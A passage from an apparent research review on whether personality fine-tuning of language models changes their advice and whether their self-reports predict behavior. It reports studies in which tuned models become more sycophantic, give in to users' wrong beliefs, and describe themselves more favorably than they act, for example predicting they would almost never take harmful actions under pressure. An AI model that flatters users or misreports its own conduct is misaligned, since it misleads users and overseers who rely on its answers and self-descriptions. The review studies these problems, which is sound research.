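In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a neutral-data control. They trained three models of about 8 billion weights on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. On average, training on the original replies lowered accuracy by 7 points on trivia, 7 on common misconceptions and 5 on medicine, while training on the warm rewrites lowered it by 7, 6 and 5. Warmth did not add to the decline, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between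 long shared conversations and short test questions.

Both studies could be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on their three largest models, and their smallest model was the one that lost general knowledge. Any such training may damage small models, which would hide the effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations. Their tests of misconceptions and medicine were multiple choice, so the models could not soften their answers.

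Their sycophancy test also can't show much harm from warmth. The untuned models resisted the user's opinion in only about 4% to 6% of cases, so they had little room to become more sycophantic.

Another of their experiments points the other way. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, with two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, firm when a user pressed a wrong opinion, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The warm models lost at most 3 points on trivia, misconceptions and medicine. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own earlier answers under pressure, they scored 7 to 29 points lower than the models trained on varied tones. They also scored lower than the untuned model in all three cases. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest gap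 could be chance. The largest is unlikely to be, but the firm replies probably also differed from the warm ones in content, so tone may not explain the whole gap.

The evidence on emotional users is also mixed. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, warm models made their largest errors with sad users. In Shi and colleagues' tests, emotional wording hurt medical reasoning most in an untuned Llama model. Its accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis-support contacts instead of an answer. The accuracy of the warm version, trained on the smaller set, fell only from 53% to 49%.

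### Advice with a high-trait and a low-trait answer

Factual questions show whether advice is wrong, but much advice has no correct answer. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a test for such cases. Its 8,000 situations cover the Big Five and the dark triad, and each has two options that suit someone high in a trait and two that suit someone low in it.

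In one item, a user takes walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. Advice to keep the social walks or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class counts as high extraversion, while advice to walk alone or try a quiet hobby counts as low.

To build TRAIT, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand 71 items from two human questionnaires into 1,600 descriptions of behavior, then wrote five situations for each with the help of a large database of everyday events. Two psychology professionals judged whether the options in a sample of 200 items were high or low in the trait, and were right 97.5% of the time. When models could reply freely, they refused to answer 3% of TRAIT's Big Five items, compared with 54% of the BFI's.

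Models often gave different answers to the five situations written for the same description. For agreeableness, their answers split three to two in 52% of cases and all five matched in 12%. Picking the agreeable answer at random 65% of the time would produce almost the same figures. A model's agreeableness in advice is therefore a slight average preference across many situations, and ten questions would be far too few to detect a change in it.

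Lee and colleagues also found that tuning models to be helpful and safe, as developers commonly do, raised agreeableness and conscientiousness in these choices and lowered extraversion and openness. Fine-tuning can evidently change which advice a model prefers, even when it doesn't target personality.

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the Big Five part of TRAIT to test whether steering a model, which means changing its internal activity without fine-tuning it, would change its advice. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one high and one low in the trait. They then looked for features, which are separable components of the model's internal activity, that were active much more often for one side of the pairs. They chose one feature per trait and strengthened or weakened it while an 8-billion-weight model gave advice.

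The table shows how often the model chose the high-trait advice. The last column gives the results of prompting the same model to have a high or low level of the trait.

| Trait | Unchanged model | Steered up / down | Prompted up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% / 63% | 76% / 61% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% / 83% | 86% / 82% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% / 40% | 57% / 21% |
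| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% / 10% | 22% / 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% / 52% | 62% / 40% |

Steering shifted the advice in the intended direction for every trait, but the change for openness was small enough to be due to chance. Prompting did better than steering on openness and extraversion but worse on neuroticism.

Strong steering can turn a model's output into nonsense, so Zhang and colleagues also had the model explain its choice and counted how many replies were coherent and followed the instructions. When they steered with their chosen features, 94% to 99% of replies met both criteria, compared with about 96% for the unchanged model.

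The check greatly changed the result for an older steering method, which adds the average difference between high-trait and low-trait text. That method appeared to make 93% of the advice neurotic, but only 14% of the replies were valid, so the model gave coherent neurotic advice in about 13% of situations, compared with 42% with the single feature. For agreeableness, however, the older method moved the advice from 81% to 42%, further than the single feature did, and almost every reply was valid.

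These results show that a trait-related change inside a model can be enough to change what it recommends. They don't show whether training on friendly replies produces the same internal change. TRAIT also can't detect a change in tone alone, because a model that recommends the same option more kindly gets the same score.

### Training on what users like

Developers may also make a model warmer without intending to. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot replies in 2023. They made one version for users in general and another that adapted to each person. Two years after the ratings, 530 of the same people talked with both versions, as well as the original model and a prompted model, without knowing which was which.

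GPT-5.4 then scored the replies on four qualities from 1 to 10. Compared with the other models, the tuned ones scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. They were also more specific (0.46 higher) and slightly less willing to commit to an opinion (0.11 lower). The training aimed only to produce replies that people preferred, not to change any of these qualities.

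Some of these changes affect the substance of advice. More specific advice is usually better, and a sycophantic reply may agree when it shouldn't. But Kirk and colleagues' definition of sycophancy also includes unwarranted flattery, which may change only the tone. The tuned models also wrote longer replies, and the researchers didn't adjust the score differences for length.

Participants preferred the tuned models, including in conversations about their emotional wellbeing, which the training data didn't cover. With length held constant, one extra point of specificity raised a participant's rating by 4.9 points out of 100, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these effects by how much training changed each trait gives about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. So participants seem to have liked the tuned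 models mainly because they were more specific, but they also rewarded sycophancy.

### Does the substance change with the tone?

Some evidence suggests that personality changes only the tone. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) compares a skeptical character and an earnest one that ran on the same model with different prompts. When asked how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, both suggested finding out whether the friend wanted feedback or reassurance, starting with the strengths and giving specific notes. For a coworker who takes credit for the user's work, both recommended a calm, direct conversation, but only the skeptical one suggested gathering evidence before going to a manager. The researchers call these results illustrative because they ran each question once, in one long conversation.

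Two characters can also sound similar but give different help. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) prompted models to act as a friend or a therapist for people seeking emotional support. Both the friend (0.35 standard deviations) and the therapist (0.48) were more soothing than the default model. But the friend endorsed the user's view more than the default did (0.21), while the therapist endorsed it less (−0.10) and more often offered another way to see the situation (0.22). The gap in endorsement was larger when users were venting than when they asked for advice.

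These studies used prompts, so they only show what could happen after fine-tuning. Together with the warmth study, they suggest that tone is easiest to change without changing substance when being kind and being accurate lead to the same answer, as in advice on how to ask a coworker for credit. The two goals conflict when a user is sad or attached to a wrong belief, and the gap between the warm and original models was widest in those cases.

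The training data matters too. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the replies. The instructions to GPT-4o were to "transform only the style", but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. Validation is harmless in a reply about trivia, but in a reply about the restaurant, telling the customer that their excitement makes perfect sense partly endorses the plan. Training examples can also teach a different kind of warmth. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that models trained on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users refused harmful requests more reliably than models given generic warmth training.

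Ibrahim and colleagues also report early evidence that warm models affirm users more in personal-advice scenarios where they shouldn't. These scenarios are closer to the restaurant case than trivia questions are, but this is a secondary result in a study about facts.

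## When do self-reports predict what a model does, and when do they fail?

A model's self-report predicts its behavior best when the question names one specific behavior and the answer is still in the conversation while the model acts. Big Five scores predict almost nothing about behavior in the models researchers have tested. Those were ordinary or prompted models, not fine-tuned toward a trait, so the results can't directly show whether a tuned model's self-reports match its behavior. They do suggest several reasons for a mismatch, which lead to different expectations for a tuned model.

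### The gap in ordinary and prompted models

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control in pursuing goals), then tested their behavior. Besides the card game and the sycophancy test, they used an implicit bias test, in which the model paired names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". They also tested honesty by asking factual questions, half of them about invented things, and recording the model's confidence in each answer. A model is overconfident if it is sure of its wrong answers, and it has a poor grasp of what it knows if its confidence changes when it reviews the same answer.

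Research on people supplied the expected direction of each link between a trait and a task. For example, people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. About 24% of the links in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, about what chance would give. Unrelated measures would produce significant links only about 5% of the time at the usual threshold, so the models' answers and behavior were probably related. But a developer who knew only a model's score couldn't have predicted whether it would show more or less of a behavior. Some larger models matched the human direction more often. Counting every link, significant or not, 82% ran in the human direction for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance.

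The study's design made links between self-reports and behavior hard to find. Each model's 27 runs differed only in the random seed, the randomness setting and the choice among three standard instructions, so its agreeableness score probably changed little from run to run. A change from 4.3 to 4.4, for example, is too small to predict much change in behavior. Trait fine-tuning can move a score by two or three points, which might make obvious a link that was too weak to detect in this study.

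The researchers also used prompts in three different styles to shift the scores. Agreeable prompts raised self-rated agreeableness in every style. Their effect on sycophancy ranged from slightly negative to modestly positive and was statistically significant in at least one style. Prompts for self-control raised self-rated self-control but didn't reliably change how many cards the models turned over.

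General questionnaire items and particular tasks may be about different things. Taubenfeld and colleagues removed much of that difference by deriving every dilemma from a questionnaire statement. They started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, kept the 155 that could be turned into advice, and reworded each as a recommendation from the model. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a recommendation that people do so. Each statement yielded 16 dilemmas, and three raters had to agree that one option fitted the statement and the other opposed it. The 25 models rated their agreement with the statements and gave advice on the dilemmas.

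The researchers compared models' self-ratings with their advice on dilemmas, using only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed. When one option is plainly better, a model's advice may reflect its judgment more than its disposition. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to an even split between two options, and these dilemmas divided people too. It is more telling that models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within single models, too, the advice often didn't favor the statements the model had endorsed most strongly, and for several traits it leaned the other way.

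### Self-reports move further than choices

Unlike the previous two studies, *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) checked on people whether its tasks measured the intended traits. Each of its 11 tasks targets one narrow part of a Big Five trait, such as trust or anxiety. The respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as an allocation of points, and explains it in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 converts both into a trait score from 1 to 5. The researchers tested tasks on groups of 47 or 94 people and kept those whose scores correlated with the same people's questionnaire answers. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness, but choosing tasks this way inflates them because some tasks pass by luck.

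Fourteen models then did the tasks and the questionnaire, and the table shows four of them. A model's overall gap is the average squared difference between its task and questionnaire scores across all five traits.

| Respondent | Agreeableness: self-report / tasks | Neuroticism: self-report / tasks | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.59 / 3.50 | 2.82 / 2.89 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 / 3.49 | 2.55 / 3.33 | 0.28 |
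| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.08 / 3.79 | 2.22 / 2.93 | 0.51 |
| GLM-5 | 4.89 / 3.95 | 1.08 / 3.39 | 1.79 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.58 / 2.51 | 1.36 / 2.95 | 2.17 |

People's self-ratings and task scores match closely on average, but they differ more for individuals, which is why the human gap is 0.45 rather than near zero. A model can therefore have a gap and still be as consistent as a person, as GPT-4o was. The large gaps come mostly from the questionnaire scores. Across all 14 models, self-rated neuroticism ranged from 1.08 to 3.00, while task scores ranged from 2.49 to 3.58. The task scores may vary less partly because the researchers rescaled the judge's scores to fit the spread of human scores.

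Yang and colleagues also prompted each model to have a high or low level of each trait, with target scores of 4 and 2. In 12 of the 14 models, the task scores were further from the target than the self-reports were. The difference was trivial for some models (0.659 against 0.655 points for DeepSeek-V3) and large for others (0.545 against 0.121 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Averaged over all the models, the task scores missed the target by about 0.59 points and the self-reports by about 0.44.

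Those averages also show that the prompts changed behavior. A model that ignored its prompt and always scored between 2 and 4 would miss the two targets by 1 point on average. The task scores missed by 0.59, so they moved roughly 40% of the way to the targets, compared with about 55% for the self-reports. The prompted traits therefore affected the models' choices less than their self-reports, but more than in Han and colleagues' sycophancy test, which found almost no effect. The effect may have been larger here because each task targeted a narrow facet that the prompt had described.

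Two other studies of models without a trained trait found partial agreement. In *AgentHabit*, the behavior a model most often reported as usual matched its most common actual behavior 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behavior. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly under strong emotion, which models often overreported. In contrast, Taubenfeld and colleagues' models described themselves as less impulsive than their advice was. Because the gap can run in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

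### Asking about one intended behavior

Broad traits predict particular acts only weakly even in people, so Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the team behind the card-game study, tested whether the questionnaire was the reason self-reports predicted behavior poorly. They used the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain particular actions. In this theory, a person's attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have shape their intention, which leads to the action. Questions based on the theory specify the action and its setting, as the item about flipping cards carefully does.

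The researchers wrote such questions for risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, and gave them to 11 models. Each set had two opposite versions; for the card game, one was about avoiding losses and the other about pursuing gains. The instructions didn't tell the models to act on their answers. The table shows the correlations between the answers and the behavior, first when both were in the same conversation and then when the task began in a new one.

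| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking (card game) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, which is within the range found between people's intentions and actions. Including implicit bias lowered the average to 0.25. Big Five scores did no better than 0.07 on the first three tasks in either arrangement. Only 3 of 88 correlations with Big Five traits were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, and two of those had the wrong sign.

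For implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to sort the names without bias produced more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and show it anyway. They had expected the inverse relationship and counted it as a success for the theory. But a developer who chose a model by its stated intentions would pick the most biased one.

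Self-reports of sycophancy fail to predict behavior for a different reason. The models' answers were fairly steady whether or not a task followed (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior changed when they answered the questions first. How much a model gave in to the user after answering the questions was unrelated to how much it gave in without them (−0.02), and for Qwen3 235B the relationship was almost perfectly reversed (−0.96). Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a way of acting tend to adopt it.

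Some of the correlation of 0.40 therefore reflects the questionnaire's influence on the model rather than its ability to predict the model's behavior. If a developer asks a model whether it intends to hold firm on the price of a used car and then has it haggle in the same conversation, it may hold firm because the question suggested it. Customers won't start by asking that question, so the developer has to ask the question and test the haggling in separate conversations.

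Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behavior when the conversations were separate. Claude 4.5 Haiku fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B, which had matched human patterns best in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The link seems to depend on the model and the task, so developers can't assume it will hold for a new model or task.

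The researchers then gave the models 30 different characters to play, hoping that a stable identity would restore the link between self-reports and behavior. The characters made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But the link stayed near zero for sycophancy (0.09) and weakened from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty, and no model that had lost the link regained it. The characters were general descriptions, not Big Five profiles, but the result resembles the prompting results above, where self-descriptions followed the prompt more closely than choices did.

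Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap between self-description and behavior by having the model, just before it acted, state its traits, identify which ones the situation involved and plan a consistent response. This reduced the average gap by 21% across 13 models. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the model of its assigned personality achieved most of the improvement (0.33 against 0.42). Here too, a model's behavior matched its self-description better when the description was in its context. A trait-tuned model usually has no such description in its prompt, so it would not get this benefit unless the developer added one.

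### Knowledge of itself or of AI assistants?

A model might answer specific questions about its behavior fairly well without knowing anything about itself. For example, it could predict that it will sometimes give in when a user insists on a wrong answer, which is probably true of almost any chatbot. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models' predictions contain anything beyond such general knowledge about chatbots.

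One study ran nine ordinary models from six labs on nine public tests of behavior, including sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. Three of the models were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers divided each test into conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each condition and compared its predictions with others that didn't depend on its view of itself.

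| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given only a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact test items | 0.35 |
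| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general predicted a model's behavior about as well as asking the model about itself, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. A model's predictions also matched other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Larger models did not give clearly better self-reports than smaller ones. Models also had no advantage in making predictions from their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its measured behavior in other conditions, its predictions reached 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same record.

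In one example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that neither it nor a capable AI assistant would ever abandon a correct answer. Because it gave 0% for every subject, its self-report couldn't rank the subjects. The average behavior of the other models ranked them with a correlation of 0.37.

Results varied across the nine tests. On ordinary academic questions, models find the same subjects hard, so there is almost nothing specific to each model to predict. On the two tests of whether agents follow a policy, almost all the variation was specific to each model, and models' predictions about themselves were more accurate than their predictions about agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' self-predictions predicted a model's behavior equally well (0.24 and 0.21), so this isn't evidence of self-knowledge. Self-predictions fell furthest behind generic predictions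 on a test of harmful actions under pressure (0.06 against 0.43). Given only a description of that test, the models predicted almost no chance that they would misbehave.

That denial was part of a wider pattern in which the models rated themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for agents in general. Showing them the test items reduced the difference to 9 points. On the academic questions, where a high rate is good, they gave higher estimates when asked about themselves.

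Other researchers have found signs of real self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. The model's predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on the first one's behavior. The textbook calls the evidence mixed, because in work on grammar, a model's judgments tracked its own word probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models can sometimes describe a policy they learned from examples that never stated it. This is the most relevant exception for trait fine-tuning, which also teaches behavior through examples.

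### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models self-knowledge by fine-tuning them on records of their own behavior. In the main version, each example showed the model questions of one kind and asked how often it would answer yes, with its own measured rate as the correct answer. They then compared each tuned model's predictions on new kinds of question with its behavior, which they measured again after the training.

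| Model | Self-prediction before training | Self-prediction after training | Change in the behavior itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

Training greatly improved two models' predictions and helped the others. It also changed the models' behavior, most of all Llama's, although the training examples asked only for predictions. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a tuned model's self-descriptions partly reflect its behavior before tuning. Their figures support this best for Qwen, whose predictions matched its old behavior (0.95) better than its new behavior (0.85). Llama's predictions matched its new behavior better (0.93, against 0.74 for the old).

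Any training that changes what a trait-tuned model says about itself also adjusts weights that produce its behavior, so a developer who corrects the self-description has to measure the behavior again. More rounds of training might make the two match, but Blandfort and Pawar report only one round.

The new self-knowledge was also narrow. On a test of discrimination, the tuned models' self-reports became more accurate, but so did predictions based only on other models, because training had made the tuned models more typical. Subtracting that effect left gains of 0.07 to 0.29 on this test. The tests of sycophancy and academic ability showed no consistent gain.

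A separate version of the training copied Binder and colleagues' approach and taught models to predict details of a single reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies went only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but haven't tested, that a model computes a single reply in one pass, so training can teach it to report information already present in that pass, but that no single pass contains its tendency across thousands of situations. This would explain why a tuned model could predict what it is about to say to a used car's owner and still be wrong about how often it gives in to sellers.

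### What each explanation predicts for a tuned model

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the gap between self-reports and behavior. All four could be true, but they imply different things about a model tuned to be more agreeable.

| Explanation | What to expect from the tuned model |
|---|---|
| Big Five questionnaires are too broad | Some behaviors change, but the agreeableness score can't show which. Questions about one behavior predict it better. |
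| Models have no stable dispositions | Behavior changes in exchanges that resemble the training data and varies unpredictably elsewhere, so no questionnaire works well. |
| Self-reports describe AI assistants in general | The model's answers about itself predict its conduct no better than another model's answers would. |
| Earlier training favors flattering answers | The score starts near the top and barely moves. After training toward an unpleasant trait, the behavior changes more than the self-report. |

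The breadth of the questionnaire is clearly part of the problem. Specific questions reached 0.40 on tasks where the Big Five reached at most 0.07. But Taubenfeld and colleagues still found a gap between self-reports and behavior after matching their dilemmas to individual questionnaire statements, and even with the actual test items, models' self-predictions reached only 0.24. The gap also persisted in the questionnaire that Contreras wrote around known differences between models. A developer who replaces the BFI with questions about haggling should expect better predictions, but would still need to test how the model haggles.

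Models appear to have at least some stable dispositions. Zhao and colleagues checked 318 features of how agents act and write during real tasks. Of these, 179 were reproducible for the same model on the same task, 118 of those also held across different kinds of task, and 79 of the 118 distinguished one model from another. The 79 features formed six groups. For instance, planful models state what they will do next at almost every step, and energetic models comment on their own checking with remarks such as "Great".

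Models can also give consistent advice. When Taubenfeld and colleagues asked the same model about the same dilemma 20 times, its answers agreed more than 90% of the time on average, even on dilemmas that split people evenly. *Your LLM, Your Style* reports that two independent halves of a behavioral test gave almost the same profile of a model (0.93), but that profiles from different registers of language agreed less, at 0.76 on average and as low as 0.37.

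These stable habits show little correlation with the agents' Big Five self-ratings. Energetic agents were no more likely to rate themselves as extraverted (correlation 0.07), and agents that wrote politely and cooperatively rated themselves slightly less agreeable (−0.20, not statistically significant). The average absolute correlation between habits and traits was 0.11, about what unrelated measures would give with 80 models. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 reliably would take about 194 models, so a link as weak as the typical human one could still exist.

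This suggests that models have lasting habits that trait training could change, but these may not be the habits the trait's name suggests. Training for agreeableness might make a model thank people more in every setting without changing how it bargains. Sycophancy seems to be one of the less stable habits, since a few questions earlier in the conversation were enough to change it. That is awkward for developers, because giving in to users is one of the main things agreeableness training might affect.

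Blandfort and Pawar's finding about generic knowledge still allows self-reports to reflect trait fine-tuning. They asked whether a model knows in which situations it behaves worse, whereas a developer who has tuned a model wants to compare it before and after training. A model could be unable to say whether it gives in more often on history or on physics and still rate itself as more agreeable after training, because the training text has given it a new character to describe. The rating would summarize that character and predict the model's behavior only as far as the model behaves like that character. One sign of this would be that the tuned model also describes AI assistants in general as more agreeable than the original model did.

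When direct measurement is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behavior of a similar model, or asking about AI agents in general. This advice doesn't help with a tuned model. The most similar model is the copy from before the training, and its behavior doesn't show what the training changed, which is what the developer wants to know.

The evidence that self-reports are biased toward flattering answers is strong for some traits and weak for others. Models understate how often they cause harm, and most of the models Yang and colleagues tested reported less neuroticism than they showed. But nine of their 14 models also reported less openness than they showed, even though people usually admire openness. Training can overcome the bias. The smaller model that Li and colleagues tuned to be disagreeable rated its agreeableness at 1.2 out of 5, though its prompt also named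 the trait.

A constant bias in self-reports would matter less for measuring the effect of tuning than for comparing models from different companies. If the original model and the tuned copy both overrate their agreeableness by half a point, the difference between them is still correct. But a questionnaire can miss changes near the ends of its scale. GLM-5 already rates its neuroticism at 1.08, where 1 is the lowest possible score, while its choices imply a score of 3.39. If a developer trained it to be calmer, the score based on its choices could fall by two points while its self-rating barely changed.

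## If only self-description is trained, does behavior follow, and does the reverse hold?

Training a model only to describe itself differently often changes its behavior, and training only its behavior often changes how it describes itself. In both cases, the change affects only some of the model's outputs.

Ordinary trait fine-tuning can't show whether training self-description changes behavior, or the reverse, because it usually changes both at once. BIG5-CHAT, for example, trained models to write like a disagreeable person while the prompt called them disagreeable. A cleaner experiment trains one and measures the other. Lulla and colleagues did this by training models on questionnaire answers and then testing them on moral dilemmas.

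### Reacting like someone who feels incapable

The most thorough test of the first direction borrows a theory from psychotherapy. Aaron Beck, whose work underlies cognitive behavioral therapy, held that people have core beliefs about themselves, such as that they are incapable. Such a belief shapes a person's first thought when a bus is late, what they remember, how they explain events and whether they try at all. Wu, Li and colleagues reasoned that if a model can pick up something like a core belief, training it on first thoughts alone should change the rest (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, 2026).

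The researchers collected 173 everyday situations and paired them with questions such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o answered as someone who held one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or being worthy, lovable or capable. This gave about 343 short replies for each belief. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies, so the models mostly learned to react like a person with the belief rather than state it. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each belief on each of ten open models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights.

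They then gave the models a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The reply to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, counted as its choice. Nine clinically trained raters matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, where guessing would match 17%. The main analysis used only the five kinds of item that the training had not covered, such as general statements about oneself, ways of coping and explanations of events.

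Before training, each belief received about a sixth of the choices on average. Training raised the trained belief's share by 14 to 24 percentage points in all ten models, to between 31% and 41%, so the models still chose replies that expressed other beliefs most of the time. Some of the rise came from a general shift toward gloomy or cheerful replies. But among choices with the same tone as the training, the trained belief accounted for 46% to 52%, compared with 33% under an even split. The exception was the training on being unlovable, which raised "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones.

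Wu and colleagues also ran a neutral-data control, which most studies of trait fine-tuning lack. They trained copies of three models on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations. These copies chose the "worthy" replies 14 to 24 points more often than before, although their training expressed no such belief. The belief itself accounted for 5 to 17 points of the increase in the "worthy" models, but without the control the researchers might have credited it with the whole increase. All six beliefs had an effect beyond that of neutral training in all three models.

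The neutral copies also changed in a way unrelated to the questionnaire. When users wrote in distress, the neutral Llama copy suggested seeking help 33 points less often than the original model, and the neutral Qwen copy 23 points less often. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training a model to talk like an ordinary person.

Another check weakens the questionnaire result. In one Llama model, the shift fell from more than 20 points to 6 when the researchers subtracted how probable each reply was after the request "Say something." The remaining shift no longer favored the trained belief over others with the same tone. Much of the original shift therefore came from training making certain kinds of sentence more likely in any context, which is closer to a habit of speech than to a belief that guides how someone interprets events.

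### What changed outside the questionnaire

The stronger evidence comes from tasks that don't involve self-description. Wu and colleagues took 817 multiple-choice questions that people often get wrong and added the option "I don't know." They looked only at questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model had answered correctly without that option. The table shows the average probability each version gave to "I don't know."

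| Model | Trained on "incapable" | Trained on "capable" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of three training runs | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% |

The incapable versions were about three to six times as likely to decline. The two versions got similar numbers of questions right when they had no option to decline, so they differed in willingness to answer rather than in knowledge. The wording of the training replies doesn't explain the result either. "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies and 5 of the "worthless" ones, yet the "worthless" training had a smaller effect.

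Both columns come from tuned models, so the ratio doesn't show how far either version moved from the original. Part of the difference could come from the "capable" training, which may have made models less ready to admit ignorance. The researchers also compared the probabilities of ready-made responses instead of having the models write their own, so they didn't test whether a user in conversation would see the same reluctance.

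Two of the 17 behaviors measured changed as the theory predicted in every set of tuned models. The first change was the "I don't know" effect. The second was that models trained on being worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on being worthy, by 13 to 15 points in Llama and Qwen and 7 in Gemma. Training on being unlovable had no clear effect of its own. Several other behaviors, such as giving up on hard problems, became more common after training on almost any negative belief.

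In a negotiation task, negative self-beliefs changed the share that models claimed by about 2 points at most. But models trained to see themselves as capable were 18 to 26 points more likely to accept an unfavorable division than models trained to see themselves as incapable, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When a user pushed back on an answer, the incapable Llama versions changed it 11 to 47 points more often than the capable ones, depending on the training run. In Qwen and Gemma the difference was practically zero, so the effect of a trained self-image on compliance can depend heavily on the model.

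All the training used the same system prompt, which told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counselor. When Wu and colleagues removed this prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the questionnaire shift shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size. Every model still chose the trained belief more often than if it had picked evenly among beliefs with the same tone. This is better evidence of a lasting change than BIG5-CHAT offers, because the models were tested without a system prompt that described the belief or the role.

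Prompting produced most of the same effects without training. The researchers described the belief to the original models in one sentence or a short character sketch, sometimes with examples, and tested four behaviors in four models. In 14 of the 16 combinations, at least one prompt reproduced the effect of training, though the effects differed a good deal in size. One sentence made the Llama model's versions differ by 34 points in how often they gave up on hard problems, compared with 13 after training. Both exceptions came from Qwen3 8B, where training raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 16 points and no prompt raised it by more than about 2.

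Wu and colleagues conclude that the behavior follows from the belief rather than from fine-tuning itself. If so, training mainly makes the behavior permanent, as it did for the characters Maiya and colleagues trained. However, the prompts were a less demanding test, because the character sketches named some of the patterns the questionnaire measured.

The models also probably did not learn something specifically about themselves. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire to ask about a person called Sam or Jordan, the models' answers shifted almost as much as their answers about themselves. Training on the same sentences presented as Sam's thoughts moved the three models' choices by 15 to 17 points, compared with 19 to 22 when the sentences were the model's own replies. A model trained to sound incapable seems to have learned partly that people in general react this way. If so, training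 a chatbot to call itself considerate might also change how it predicts a seller will behave.

### Telling a model what "I" refers to

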